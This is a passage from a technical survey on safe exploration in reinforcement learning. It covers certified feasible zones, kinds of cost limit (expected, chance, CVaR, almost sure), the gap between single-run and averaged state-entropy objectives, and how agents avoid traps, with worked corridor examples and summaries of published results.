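The SEE algorithm starts with an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. Each list must include the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which every listed outcome stays within the zone and breaks no constraint. SEE alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that zone to delete listed outcomes that contradict the data or the assumed Lipschitz constant. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, which provides more data.

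The process stops at an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and more data from it can't shorten the lists. To expand the zone further, the agent needs a stronger continuity assumption. Yang and colleagues also proved that without any such assumption, the agent could never expand the initial zone, because data from inside it would give no information about the outside.

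On a simulated pendulum, SEE found only 52% of the true feasible zone, either because the equilibrium itself covers only that much or because the algorithm approximates the deletion step, which is hard to compute exactly. On a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, it found 96%. The assumed Lipschitz constant can matter a lot, as in a third task where the agent accelerates a moving point and the true constant is 1.73.

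| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 16% almost entirely prevented exploration. Underestimating it is worse, because the agent may then rule out the true outcome and enter a dangerous state. A designer who doesn't know the constant therefore has good reason to overestimate it, even though the agent may hardly move.

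### What certification does to coverage

For example, this limits a coverage-seeking agent in a corridor of 20 states. The agent starts in state 1, can step left, step right or stay put, and measures the exact safety value of each state it visits. A state is safe if its value is at least 0. The agent knows that the value changes by at most 0.8 between neighbouring states.

| State | 1–7 | 8 | 9–11 | 12 | 13–20 |
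|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 |

All 20 states are safe. From the value of 2 in state 1, the agent can certify states 2 and 3, since the value in state 3 must be at least 2 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. It continues in this way to state 9, where the value is 0.4. State 10 could then have a value as low as −0.4, so the agent can't certify it.

The agent can spread its visits evenly over nine states, which gives an entropy of ln 9 = 2.20 nats, compared with ln 20 = 3.00 for the whole corridor. More time or better measurements of the first nine states wouldn't change this. A corridor in which state 10 really has a value of −0.4 would produce exactly the same data, so no algorithm with the same knowledge could enter state 10 and be safe in both corridors.

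If the agent assumed a maximum change of 2.1, it would never leave state 1. If it wrongly assumed 0.4, it would certify state 10 as safe in both corridors and enter the unsafe one.

The return condition can reduce coverage even where there is no danger. Suppose a one-way door separates states 4 and 5. Everything behind it is safe, but the agent couldn't get back to the start, so the condition keeps it in the first four states, for an entropy of 1.39 nats. ActSafe's rule would let the agent through because nothing behind the door has a cost. Reachability penalties discourage such a step without forbidding it.

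With a limit on average cost, the agent could also get past state 9, because it could enter state 10 in a small fraction of its runs and discover that state 10 is safe.

An agent can certify states on the far side if it gets information from somewhere other than the states it has visited. Yang and colleagues note that, to explore a safe region cut off from the first one, the agent would need a new start inside it. Seeing nearby states before entering them also helps. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent sees the heights of neighbouring squares from where it stands, so it doesn't need to assume they are similar to the height of its own square. With the same ability, the corridor agent could measure state 10 from state 9 and go on to cover all 20 states.

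## What changes when the limit must hold in every run, not on average?

Most of the algorithms so far, from CEM to SWEET, keep a policy's average cost within a limit. A designer who cares about what happens in each run needs another kind of limit. The stricter kinds can reduce the agent's coverage, and in some environments no policy meets them.

### Four kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of one run, which varies from run to run, and let b be the highest total cost the designer accepts. F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of runs don't exceed.

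| Kind of limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ b | The average over all runs is at most b |
| Chance constraint | Pr(C > b) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of runs cost more than b |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du ≤ b, with u from 1−α to 1 | The worst share α of runs cost at most b on average |
| Almost sure | Pr(C ≤ b) = 1 | No run costs more than b |

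Take a policy that enters a hazard of cost 1 in 5% of its runs and does no harm in the rest. With b = 0.05, it meets the expected limit. It fails a 1% chance constraint, because 5% of its runs cost more than 0.05. Its worst 1% of runs cost 1 on average, twenty times the limit, and an almost-sure limit rules it out. Two other policies have the same average cost:

| Policy | Average cost | Runs above 0.05 | Average over the worst 1% | Worst run |
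|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Cost 0.05 in every run | 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost 10 in 0.5% of runs | 0.05 | 0.5% | 5 | 10 |

All three policies meet the expected limit. The last one also passes the 1% chance constraint, although its worst run does ten times as much harm as the worst run of the policy that fails that constraint. A chance constraint depends on how many runs go over the limit, not how far over they go. CVaR accounts for both.

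*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) approximates CVaR with this integral. A common shortcut averages all runs at or above a cutoff, but it can underestimate CVaR when most runs have zero cost. For the first policy and the worst 10% of runs, the cutoff is a cost of 0, so the shortcut averages every run and gives 0.05, while the integral gives 0.5.

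For the same b, an almost-sure limit implies the CVaR limit, which implies both the expected limit and a chance constraint with δ = α. Different kinds of limit also coincide in two useful cases. The first is a limit of zero with non-negative costs, which *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a "hard" limit, unlike the usual "soft" limits on the average. The second is a run that ends at the first harm. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, use the fact that the total damage is then 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of harm. A 1% chance constraint is then an expected limit of 0.01, which CEM could enforce without modification. An entropy maximiser would still cause harm in 1% of runs whenever the limit binds.

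A limit can also apply to each step instead of the whole run. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls such limits state-wise. But small risks at each step add up over a run. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a guarantee of perfect safety as impractical and sets its tolerance for a whole decision horizon.

SWEET's guarantee holds "with high probability", but that refers to the chance that learning goes well, so it isn't a chance constraint.

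### Working backwards from the harm

To find the policies that can never do harm, start at the harm and work backwards:

1. Remove every state-action pair that could cause harm at once, however unlikely the harm is.
2. If a state has no actions left, treat it as harmful, and remove every pair that could lead to it.
3. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

Any policy that uses only the remaining pairs is safe. If the starting state has lost all its actions, no policy meets the limit.

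An agent starts in state 1 of a corridor of ten states, with a hazard in state 10. It can step left, step right or stay put. If its moves never slip, the procedure removes only the step from state 9 into state 10. The agent can then visit the other nine states equally often in the long run, for an entropy of 2.20 nats.

Now suppose the floor in state 9 is slippery, so every action there carries a 1% chance of sliding into state 10. Because no action in state 9 is sure to avoid harm, the agent must never step from state 8 to state 9. It can cover only eight states, for an entropy of 2.08 nats.

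If the floor is slippery everywhere, state 8 must be excluded too, because the agent could slide from there into state 9. The same argument then excludes state 7, and so on back to state 1, so no policy qualifies. An almost-sure limit rules out both an agent that walks straight into the hazard and one that always steps left, even though the second would take nearly 10¹⁸ steps on average to reach it.

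A chance constraint that allows a 1% risk of entering the hazard over a 200-step run would let the agent explore this corridor. If the agent covers the first eight states evenly, it spends about 25 steps in state 8. On each of those steps, it has a 1% chance of sliding into state 9, where it has another 1% chance of sliding into the hazard before it can step back. The total risk is about 0.25% per run. The remaining 0.75% would allow roughly 0.75 extra steps in state 9 per run.

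### Learning which actions to avoid

The procedure needs a list of possible transitions. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, showed how an agent can learn the result without one. They define a barrier function B*(s,a), which is 0 if some way of continuing from s after action a makes harm impossible, and −∞ otherwise. It satisfies

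B*(s,a) = E[ln(1−D) + max over a′ of B*(s′,a′)],

where D is 1 if the step causes damage and 0 if not, and s′ is the next state. The logarithm is 0 for a safe step and −∞ for a damaging one. An average that includes −∞ with any positive probability is itself −∞, which is why the size of the probability doesn't matter.

The agent starts with B = 0 everywhere and repeatedly tries a pair that it hasn't yet ruled out. It sets B to −∞ for good if the step causes damage or leads to a state with no pairs left. It never rules out a safe pair this way. The expected number of samples until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

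(L+1) × (|S||A| / p_min) × ln(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and its damage. For the corridor that is slippery only in state 9, with 30 pairs, a p_min of 1% and a delay of one step, the bound is about 20,600 samples. It contains no accuracy ε, because the agent only has to detect that harm is possible and doesn't need to estimate how likely it is.

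But the agent detects harm by causing it. Castellano and colleagues accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable and prove only that the expected number of unsafe actions is finite. The agent also can't distinguish a safe state-action pair from an unsafe one that hasn't caused damage yet. If the slip had a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the bound would rise to about 206 million samples. An agent that stops earlier may still be using unsafe actions that it considers safe. The method therefore suits simulators and settings where the agent can survive the damage.

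Castellano and colleagues tested this method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. For 2 million episodes, the robot took random actions among those it hadn't ruled out. A new agent then learned to reach a goal using only the remaining actions. It succeeded in 100 of 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent succeeded in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes and the same number after 50,000. The comparison doesn't count the 2 million practice episodes, many of which presumably ended in a collision. The restricted agent also stayed further from the obstacle, so it gave up some floor space that an agent maximizing coverage would visit.

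Once the agent knows the barrier, maximising state entropy is no harder than before, because removing a state-action pair only adds a linear constraint on the visitation distribution.

### When the limit allows some damage

An almost-sure limit can also allow a fixed amount of damage per run, at most Δ units. A policy that looks only at the current state can then perform badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a one-state example in which going left gives one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right ends the run. The best policy goes left exactly Δ times and then right. A policy that ignores its past and goes left with probability p > 0 has a p^(Δ+1) chance of exceeding the limit. The only memoryless policy that meets the limit therefore always goes right and earns nothing.

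If expected damage is limited to 5 units, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6. It does 5 units of damage on average, but a third of its runs exceed 5, and one in 38 reaches 20 or more.

The remedy is to add the remaining damage allowance to the state. Castellano and colleagues proved that, with this addition, policies without any other memory do as well as policies that remember the whole run. They also compute the smallest allowance k*(s,a) that makes an action safe:

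k*(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [1 if the step to s′ can cause damage, otherwise 0, plus the smallest k*(s′,a′)].

In the corridor that is slippery only in state 9, an allowance doesn't make state 9 usable. After sliding into the hazard, the agent has to come back through state 9, where it could slide again. This could repeat any number of times, so k* is infinite there.

Memory can matter more for coverage than the kind of limit does. Take the open environment with ten states, two of them hazards, in which the agent can move from any state to any other. The limit is 10 hazard steps in a 200-step run. One policy picks its next state using the same probabilities at every step, and the other counts its hazard steps. The table, derived from the definitions, shows the most time each policy can spend in the hazards and the resulting entropy.

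| Limit on hazard steps | Fixed odds: hazard time | Fixed odds: entropy | Counting: hazard time | Counting: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on average | 5% | 2.21 | 5% | 2.21 |
| 10 on average in the worst 5% of runs | 2.5% | 2.16 | 5% | 2.21 |
| More than 10 in at most 1% of runs | 2.4% | 2.16 | 5.95% | 2.22 |
| Never more than 10 | 0% | 2.08 | 5% | 2.21 |

With fixed odds of 5%, the agent spends 10 steps in hazards on average but more than 10 in 42% of runs. To meet the stricter limits, it has to average well below 10 steps, and to meet the almost-sure limit, it has to avoid the hazards altogether. The counting policy spends exactly 10 steps in hazards in every run and loses no coverage.

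The chance constraint gives the highest entropy of all because it doesn't limit how far the rare violating runs can go. In 99 runs out of 100, the best counting policy spends 10 steps in the hazards. In the remaining run, the constraint lets it exceed the limit by any amount, so it spends all 200 steps there. A designer who wants a chance constraint on a coverage-seeking agent should also cap the hazard steps in the worst run.

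If an algorithm treats the remaining allowance as part of the state and maximises the entropy of this larger state, the agent gains entropy by passing through every value of the allowance, which it can do only by causing damage. The entropy should therefore be calculated over the original states only.

### What it takes to learn a chance constraint

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) also adds the remaining allowance to the state. Its algorithm samples every action in every state, builds an estimated transition table, and computes the probability of exceeding the limit from each combination of state, allowance and step. Where the table is uncertain, the algorithm assumes the most harmful transitions that fit the data. One set of samples then gives a valid upper bound on that probability for every policy at once.

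The number of samples depends on a margin ρ, measured in probability. If at most a share δ of runs may exceed the limit, Lu and Yi compare the learned policy with the best policy that exceeds it with probability at most δ − ρ, and they assume that such a policy exists. The learned policy must satisfy the real limit δ and earn a return within ε of that comparison policy. With a discount factor γ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes

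|S||A| × [1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²)]

samples. The first term is the usual price of learning a good policy without any limit. The second is the price of safety, and Lu and Yi proved a matching lower bound: even if all rewards are zero, any learner needs on the order of **|S||A|/((1−γ)ρ²)** samples in the worst case. With 20 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, that is 3.2 million samples for a margin of 5 percentage points and 320 million for half a point.

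In the hard case behind the lower bound, each state has one hidden safe action, and every other action raises the chance of failure per step by an amount proportional to (1−γ)ρ. To meet the limit, the learner must find the safe action in at least 31 of every 32 states. Telling such similar failure rates apart takes about 1/((1−γ)ρ²) samples per action. The limit δ here is above 20%, so the proof doesn't show that a 1% limit needs as many samples for the same ρ. Rare events usually vary less, which makes their probability easier to estimate.

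The upper bound requires strong conditions. Each action can lead to only a few different states, the learner can sample any state and action at will, and it considers only deterministic policies. The bound also relies on a planner to solve the resulting problem, which Lu and Yi prove is NP-hard in general, even when the agent knows the transitions. Nothing limits the harm done while sampling.

A designer could enforce a chance constraint more easily by setting an expected limit of δ × b, since an average that low can't leave more than a share δ of runs above b. Lu and Yi compared this with their own method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where overloads could exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs, which made the expected limit 0.045. Their method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per state-action pair. The method with the expected limit returned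 no policy with up to 10,000 samples, because no policy met the limit once error margins were included. With perfect knowledge of the grid, it earned only 0.2% less than their method, so its main drawback here was needing more data.

Their second algorithm handles random policies, which are often needed to visit states as evenly as possible. It tests the finished policy on fresh runs. With one constraint, a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 runs. If at most 1% of runs may exceed the safety limit, the policy passes when at most 0.5% of the test runs do, so a policy that barely passes exceeds the limit in about 370 of them.

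### An agent too cautious to explore

In practice, a CVaR limit can keep an agent from exploring a safe route. McCarthy and colleagues put agents in a grid world with two routes to a goal. On the short route, a guard occasionally appears and causes a very high cost, while the long route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent with an ordinary expected limit took the short route. An agent with a CVaR limit, trained with a method called Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, should have taken the long one. But when the guard was rare enough, this agent took neither route and never reached the goal. They attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost, which the agent never corrected because it didn't take that route.

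Their solution is a separate exploration policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. With this policy, the agent found the long route. Being less cautious in training made the agent safer at deployment. This works in a simulator, but on a real robot it would shift the risk to training.

### Matching the limit to the harm

An expected limit fits quantities that add up across runs, such as electricity bills or wear on a motor, because a low total in one run can make up for a high total in another. It fits a battery less well than the electric-vehicle example suggests, because charge saved on Monday's trip doesn't help a car that runs flat on Tuesday. A chance constraint fits the battery, since going over the limit by a little is about as bad as going over by a lot. CVaR is better when the size of the overrun matters, as with collisions at different speeds.

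An almost-sure limit makes sense for irreparable harm that the agent can avoid. If every action has a tiny chance of causing the harm, the limit rejects every policy. Designers often avoid this by leaving the least likely transitions out of the model. The guarantee then holds only for the model, so the real system is still under a chance constraint, where the allowed chance of harm is the probability that the model is wrong.

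### State entropy under other limits

Very little work combines state entropy with any limit other than one on the average. Wolf and colleagues' review of constrained entropy maximisation names two main examples, Yang and Spaan's CEM and *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023). The second has a chance constraint. It trains robots in simulators whose physical properties, such as friction and mass, vary from run to run. Its method, DORAEMON, makes this variation as wide as possible while the robot still succeeds in at least a chosen share of runs.

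But the entropy here is that of the simulator's settings, not of the states the robot visits. The algorithm can choose the settings directly, whereas an exploring agent has to reach each state through its environment. Still, a similar estimation problem arises. DORAEMON uses old runs to predict the success rate for a wider range of settings, and if the prediction is too high, the constraint can fail after an update. When that happens, it looks for nearby settings with the highest predicted success rate and continues from there. Tiboni and colleagues found this step crucial for recovering performance.

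Other near-exceptions differ in what they maximise. *Guardian* (2025) enforces a hard limit by allowing only the actions that an external rule permits in each state, but it rewards the entropy of actions, which doesn't ensure coverage of states. Moldovan and Abbeel limit the probability that the agent can't get home, and their agent collects exploration bonuses instead of entropy. When their planner proposes several actions at random, they pick the safest, which protects the agent but removes the randomness that covering states evenly can require.

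One reason for the gap is that Wolf and colleagues' method, like most of the theory, handles limits that depend only on the average visit distribution, whereas a chance constraint also depends on how hazard time varies between runs. In the open environment, the fixed-odds policy with 5% hazard time and the counting policy have identical average visits, but the fixed-odds policy exceeds 10 hazard steps in 42% of runs and the counting policy never does.

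Adding the count to the state closes the gap in principle. The probability of exceeding the limit is then the share of runs that end with a count above the limit, which is linear in the visits to the enlarged states. The entropy of the original states is still concave in those visits, so the problem is convex again. But over 200 steps with a limit of 10, the table for the ten-state example grows to 10 states × 12 count values × 200 steps, or 24,000 entries, and costs that need several decimal places make it much larger.

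## What changes when only a single run counts?

A designer can limit safety cost and measure coverage either on average or in each run. Nearly all methods so far maximise the entropy of state visits averaged over many runs, including EVE, a 2026 algorithm by Adamczyk and colleagues that computes a policy from the eigenvectors of a matrix instead of from sampled runs. But if a robot searches a damaged building only once, the average may describe that run badly.

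### Full coverage on average, one room per run

Suppose an agent starts in a hallway with two rooms, enters one at random, and can't leave it. With a discount factor of 0.9, its visits averaged over many runs are 10% in the hallway and 45% in each room, for an entropy of 0.95 nats out of a possible 1.10. In any one run, though, the agent sees only the hallway and one room, and the entropy of that run's visits is 0.33 nats.

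Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, used an environment like this to show that the averaged objective can favour the less informative action. Their agent starts with two actions. One is a test that leads to a room that depends on an unknown fact about the environment, so the agent learns the fact from where it lands. The other leads to a random room, which tells the agent nothing. The test always leads to the same room in a given environment, so its averaged entropy is only 0.33 nats, compared with 0.95 for the random action. Viteri and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises the averaged entropy takes the random action, for any discount factor. The extra 0.62 nats come entirely from differences between runs.

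The alternative is to calculate the entropy of each run's visits first and average afterwards. Mutti and colleagues proposed this as the single-run objective:

E[H(d_run)], where d_run(s) is the share of one run that the agent spends in state s.

Because entropy is concave, the single-run value can't exceed the entropy of the averaged visits. In the two-room example, both actions get 0.33 nats under the single-run objective, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid the test, but it has no reason to choose it either.

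### Two excursions from the centre

The objectives can also conflict when the agent is free to move around. Suppose a centre state has a left and a right neighbour. In each four-step run, the agent starts in the centre, visits either neighbour, returns to the centre and again visits either neighbour.

A run that visits both neighbours spends half its time in the centre and a quarter on each side, which gives an entropy of 1.040 nats. A run that visits the same neighbour twice has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A memoryless policy that flips a fair coin in the centre visits both sides in half its runs, so its expected entropy per run is 0.866 nats, and no other bias does better. A policy that remembers its first excursion and then goes the other way gets 1.040 nats every time. The two policies score the same under the averaged objective, because across runs both spend an average of half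 their time in the centre and a quarter on each side.

A policy with a clock but no memory would also do well here, by always going left first and right second. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, used an environment where this doesn't work. The agent starts on the left or the right at random, then moves to the centre, where it chooses a side. It can't tell from a clock where it started. In a four-step run, any policy without memory therefore repeats its starting side half the time and has an expected entropy of 0.866 nats, while a policy with memory again gets 1.040.

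### Memory is enough, and hard to use well

Mutti and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy with memory can always maximise the single-run objective. They treat the whole history of the run as the state and give the entropy of the run's state visits as a reward at the last step. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

They also proved that memoryless policies fall short whenever the best of them has to randomise. If such a policy takes the best action with probability p, it loses at least (1−p) times the gap between the best and second-best outcomes. After a first excursion to the left, the best outcome is 1.040 nats, the second-best is 0.693 and p is 1/2, so the loss is 0.173, exactly the difference between the two policies above. Memoryless policies randomise to make up for not knowing the history, so a policy that knows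 it doesn't need to.

The drawback is that S states and T steps allow up to S^T histories, which is 10^200 for the ten-state environment and a 200-step run. Mutti and colleagues proved that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every environment unless P = NP. The order of visits doesn't affect the entropy, so the agent can store how often it has visited each state instead of the full history. That still leaves about 2 × 10^15 possible combinations of counts by the end of the same run.

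Mutti and colleagues computed the best policies exactly in small environments. In a three-state version of the centre example with nine steps, the policy with memory produced the ideal run every time, while the memoryless one often didn't. In River Swim, a three-state test in which the far state is hard to reach, both policies reached that state equally well, but only the one with memory could then even out its visits to the other two.

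Several less demanding kinds of memory have been suggested, such as the last few states, a fading trace of past visits or a recurrent neural network. How much memory is enough depends on the environment. In the three-state example, the agent only needs to know which side it has just come from. In River Swim, any memory window shorter than the run loses some entropy.

### How large is the gap, and does it fade?

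The same problem affects every objective that isn't a simple sum of rewards. A companion paper, *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022), disputes three assumptions: that optimising for many runs is as good as optimising for a few, that these problems are only slightly harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that memoryless policies suffice.

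The paper bounds the loss from optimising for many runs when only n will count. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is very loose. For three states, six steps and an objective whose slope is at most 1, it is about 138 when n = 1, while the entropy of three states can't exceed 1.10 nats. The bound falls below 0.1 only at about 1.9 million runs. The paper's experiment with six-step runs is better evidence. Over 1,000 runs, the policy optimised for a single run always spread its visits evenly, while the policy optimised for the average sometimes produced uneven runs.

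The companion paper also suggested that the gap fades when runs are infinitely long. In the centre example, it does shrink as runs get longer: a coin-flipping policy loses 0.17 nats with two excursions, 0.027 with ten and 0.0025 with a hundred, because the lefts and rights even out. More generally, if a fixed memoryless policy keeps returning to the same set of states in every run, the long-run share of time in each state is also the same in every run. Adamczyk and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so their averaged objective isn't misleading for a long enough run.

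Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the gap can persist however long the run lasts. Their counterexample is a start state with two absorbing neighbours, like the hallway with two rooms, where the agent never leaves the neighbour it enters. They also proved a lower bound on the gap, which for entropy is half the variance across runs in each state's share of visits, summed over states. If the agent is equally likely to enter either room and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is 0.20 nats and the true gap is 0.62 nats.

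### A planner for single runs

Santos and colleagues' 2025 paper avoids computing a policy for every possible history. Their agent plans only for the history it actually has. It keeps a running tally of its visits, with later visits discounted, and repeats four steps:

1. From its current state and tally, it simulates many possible continuations of the run.
2. It scores each continuation by the evenness of the whole run, including the part already behind it.
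3. It spends more simulations on the actions that have scored well so far.
4. It takes the best action, updates the tally and plans again from the new state.

Santos and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, with 4,000 iterations per step. They compared it with random actions and with the best policy for the averaged objective. The table shows their results for entropy, measured over state-action pairs and rescaled to between 0 and 1. Lower scores mean more even visits, and each figure is the mean of ten runs.

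| Environment | Random actions | Best policy for the average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small illustrative example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| FrozenLake grid | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Taxi grid | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Mountain car, on a 10 × 10 grid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the three larger environments, optimising for the average barely beat random actions, and planning for the single run gained at least twice as much again. All the scores there are still high because the discount factor was 0.9, which gives little weight to anything after the first ten or so steps, and no agent can cover a large environment in that time.

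The planner needs a simulator of the environment, and its tally has one entry per state-action pair, which is impractical for large environments. Its error bound also assumes the objective's slope is bounded. For entropy, this requires a minimum share of time on every state-action pair, so a single run that misses a pair doesn't meet the condition. The entropy tests didn't include a cost.

### The price of a hazardous visit

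Suppose the right-hand state in the centre example is hazardous and each visit has a cost of 1. Some finite penalty then keeps the agent out completely under the single-run objective, whereas the earlier proof about first visits showed that none does under the averaged objective.

A run that visits both sides has an entropy of 1.040 nats, and a run that goes left twice has 0.693. Visiting the right side therefore adds 0.347 nats. If the penalty is higher than that, the agent goes left twice in every run. The next table, derived from the definitions, compares the two objectives.

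| Penalty per visit (nats) | Right-hand visits per run, single-run objective | Right-hand visits per run, averaged objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0007 |

The difference arises because an agent that visits a state at all in a four-step run spends at least a quarter of the run there, whereas a share averaged over many runs can be arbitrarily small. The threshold doesn't depend on memory, since a memoryless policy trained on the single-run objective also stops visiting the right-hand state at 0.347 nats.

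In longer runs, a single visit is usually worth less. If an agent can move between any two states, replacing one of its n visits to a safe state with a first visit to a hazard raises the run's entropy by

[n ln n − (n−1) ln(n−1)] / T.

In the ten-state environment with two hazards, an agent that avoids the hazards visits each safe state 25 times in 200 steps, and its first hazardous step would add 0.021 nats of entropy. A penalty just above 0.021 nats per hazardous step therefore keeps the agent out of both hazards. At the same penalty, an agent with the averaged objective would still spend about 0.75 steps per run in them on average.

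Keeping the agent out takes a much larger penalty when the hazard is a bridge. In the earlier example with two groups of four safe states and one hazard between them, a single crossing in a 200-step run is worth 0.71 nats, or 34 times as much. A designer who doesn't know the map can use a cruder threshold of ln S per visit, where S is the number of states. The entropy of a run never exceeds ln S, so a penalty above this threshold always keeps the agent out if every action has a certain outcome and the agent can avoid the hazard. For ten states, the threshold is 2.30 nats.

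This reasoning fails if the agent can enter the hazard by accident. Suppose a ledge doubles the number of states the agent can cover, adding about 0.69 nats of entropy, but has a 1% chance of causing one hazardous step. The expected penalty is a hundredth of the penalty per visit, so the agent takes the ledge unless the penalty per visit exceeds about 69 nats.

### An expected limit still gets spent

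If an expected-cost limit replaces the penalty, the agent makes hazardous visits again. Suppose it may visit the right-hand state at most 0.1 times per run, on average. A visit raises a run's entropy by 0.347 nats, so the best policy for the single-run objective visits the right-hand state in one run out of ten and goes left twice in the others. Its expected entropy is 0.728 nats, compared with 0.693 for an agent that never goes right. The agent uses its whole allowance, as it does under the averaged objective.

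Changing the objective doesn't affect the limit, because the expected cost is the same however many runs count. The companion paper lists ordinary rewards with a linear cost limit among the few objectives for which one run and many runs are equivalent. A designer who moves to the single-run objective because the robot will run only once should therefore look at the limit too. A limit below one visit that had to hold in every run would rule out the right-hand state.

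The expected limit also affects the policy in two ways. First, deterministic policies with memory are no longer enough, because the agent has to choose at random which runs will include the hazard. Second, no fixed penalty can replace the limit. With a penalty below 0.347 nats per visit, the agent visits the hazard in every run, which is ten times the limit. With a higher penalty, it never visits. At exactly 0.347, every mixture of the two behaviors scores the same. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty during training, as CEM does, could therefore switch back and forth between them. Under the averaged objective, a penalty of 0.74 nats per visit would produce exactly 0.1 visits per run.

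### Guarding against runs with poor coverage

The single-run objective is still an average over runs, so it can be high even when a few runs have very poor coverage. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, studied this problem for an agent that will face one of several environments and doesn't choose which. They maximise the conditional value at risk of the run's entropy, which is the average entropy over the fraction α of runs with the lowest entropy.

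αMEPOL extends MEPOL, the algorithm used as a baseline for CEM. In each round, it draws a batch of environments, runs the policy once in each and estimates each run's entropy from the distances between visited states. It then updates the policy using only the fraction α of runs with the lowest entropy. With α = 1, it uses all the runs.

The main test had two versions of a floor plan with four rooms joined by narrow hallways. In 80% of runs, a slope helped the agent reach the far rooms, and in the other 20% it worked against the agent. With α = 0.2, αMEPOL matched MEPOL's average entropy and did about equally well on both slopes, while MEPOL did very well on the easy slope and badly on the hard one.

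The difference carried over to later tasks. On the hard slope, an agent pretrained with MEPOL learned to reach random goals no better than an agent with no pretraining, whereas an agent pretrained with αMEPOL learned well on both slopes. αMEPOL also did better in the harder version of tests with ten floor plans, a simulated four-legged robot on stairs, and an agent that saw only images, though with images it did slightly worse in the easier version. Mutti and colleagues treat α as a choice about how much average performance to give up to improve the worst case, so it has no single correct value.

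"Risk" here means poor coverage, and the objective does not penalise unsafe states, so it can push an agent towards harm. If the right-hand state in the centre example is hazardous, the runs that avoid it have the lowest entropy, and the algorithm tries to change those runs. Without a penalty or a limit, the best policy goes right once in every run. Similarly, if some buildings were hard to explore because half their rooms lay beyond an unguarded stairwell, runs that avoided the stairwell would score worst, and training would concentrate on them.

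Under a strict limit, by contrast, the agent neither gains nor loses by using its allowance. With α = 0.2 and at most 0.1 hazardous visits per run on average, at least 90% of runs skip the right-hand state, and the worst 20% average 0.693 nats whatever the agent does in the other runs. To keep the agent out of that state, the designer would have to add a penalty, and in this case any penalty above zero is enough.

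## Do entropy-maximising agents avoid traps and irreversible steps unprompted?

Each safeguard described so far needs a designer to supply a cost function for danger, a safe baseline policy or a requirement that the agent can return. Agents that maximise some other kinds of entropy should avoid traps without these safeguards, because a trapped agent can't explore any further, but maximising state entropy doesn't guarantee this.

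### Path entropy makes some traps costly

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it has no reward and maximises path entropy, the summed entropy of its future actions and transitions:

V(s) = E[ Σ γ^t ( H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ) ], starting from s.

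H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's action in state s, and H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state after action a. The weight β sets how much random transitions count, and they set it to zero in most of their experiments. Path entropy doesn't depend on which states the agent has already visited, so an agent pacing at random in one small room can have as much path entropy as one that covers a whole building.

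Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as a state with a single action, doing nothing, which the agent must repeat forever. Action and state entropy are both zero there, so an agent that enters gives up all its future path entropy. Food has value only because it postpones death.

An environment with nine ordinary states and one trap, used in the rest of this section, shows how strong the effect is. From any ordinary state, the agent can move to any of the nine, including its current one, or step into the trap. When moves are deterministic, the best policy picks each move with probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)), where s′ is the next state. The trap has a value of 0, and an ordinary state has a value of about ln 9/(1−γ), or 220 nats for a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore steps into the trap about once in 10^95 moves. With a discount factor of 0.5, it looks only a step or two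 ahead and enters the trap once in 83 moves.

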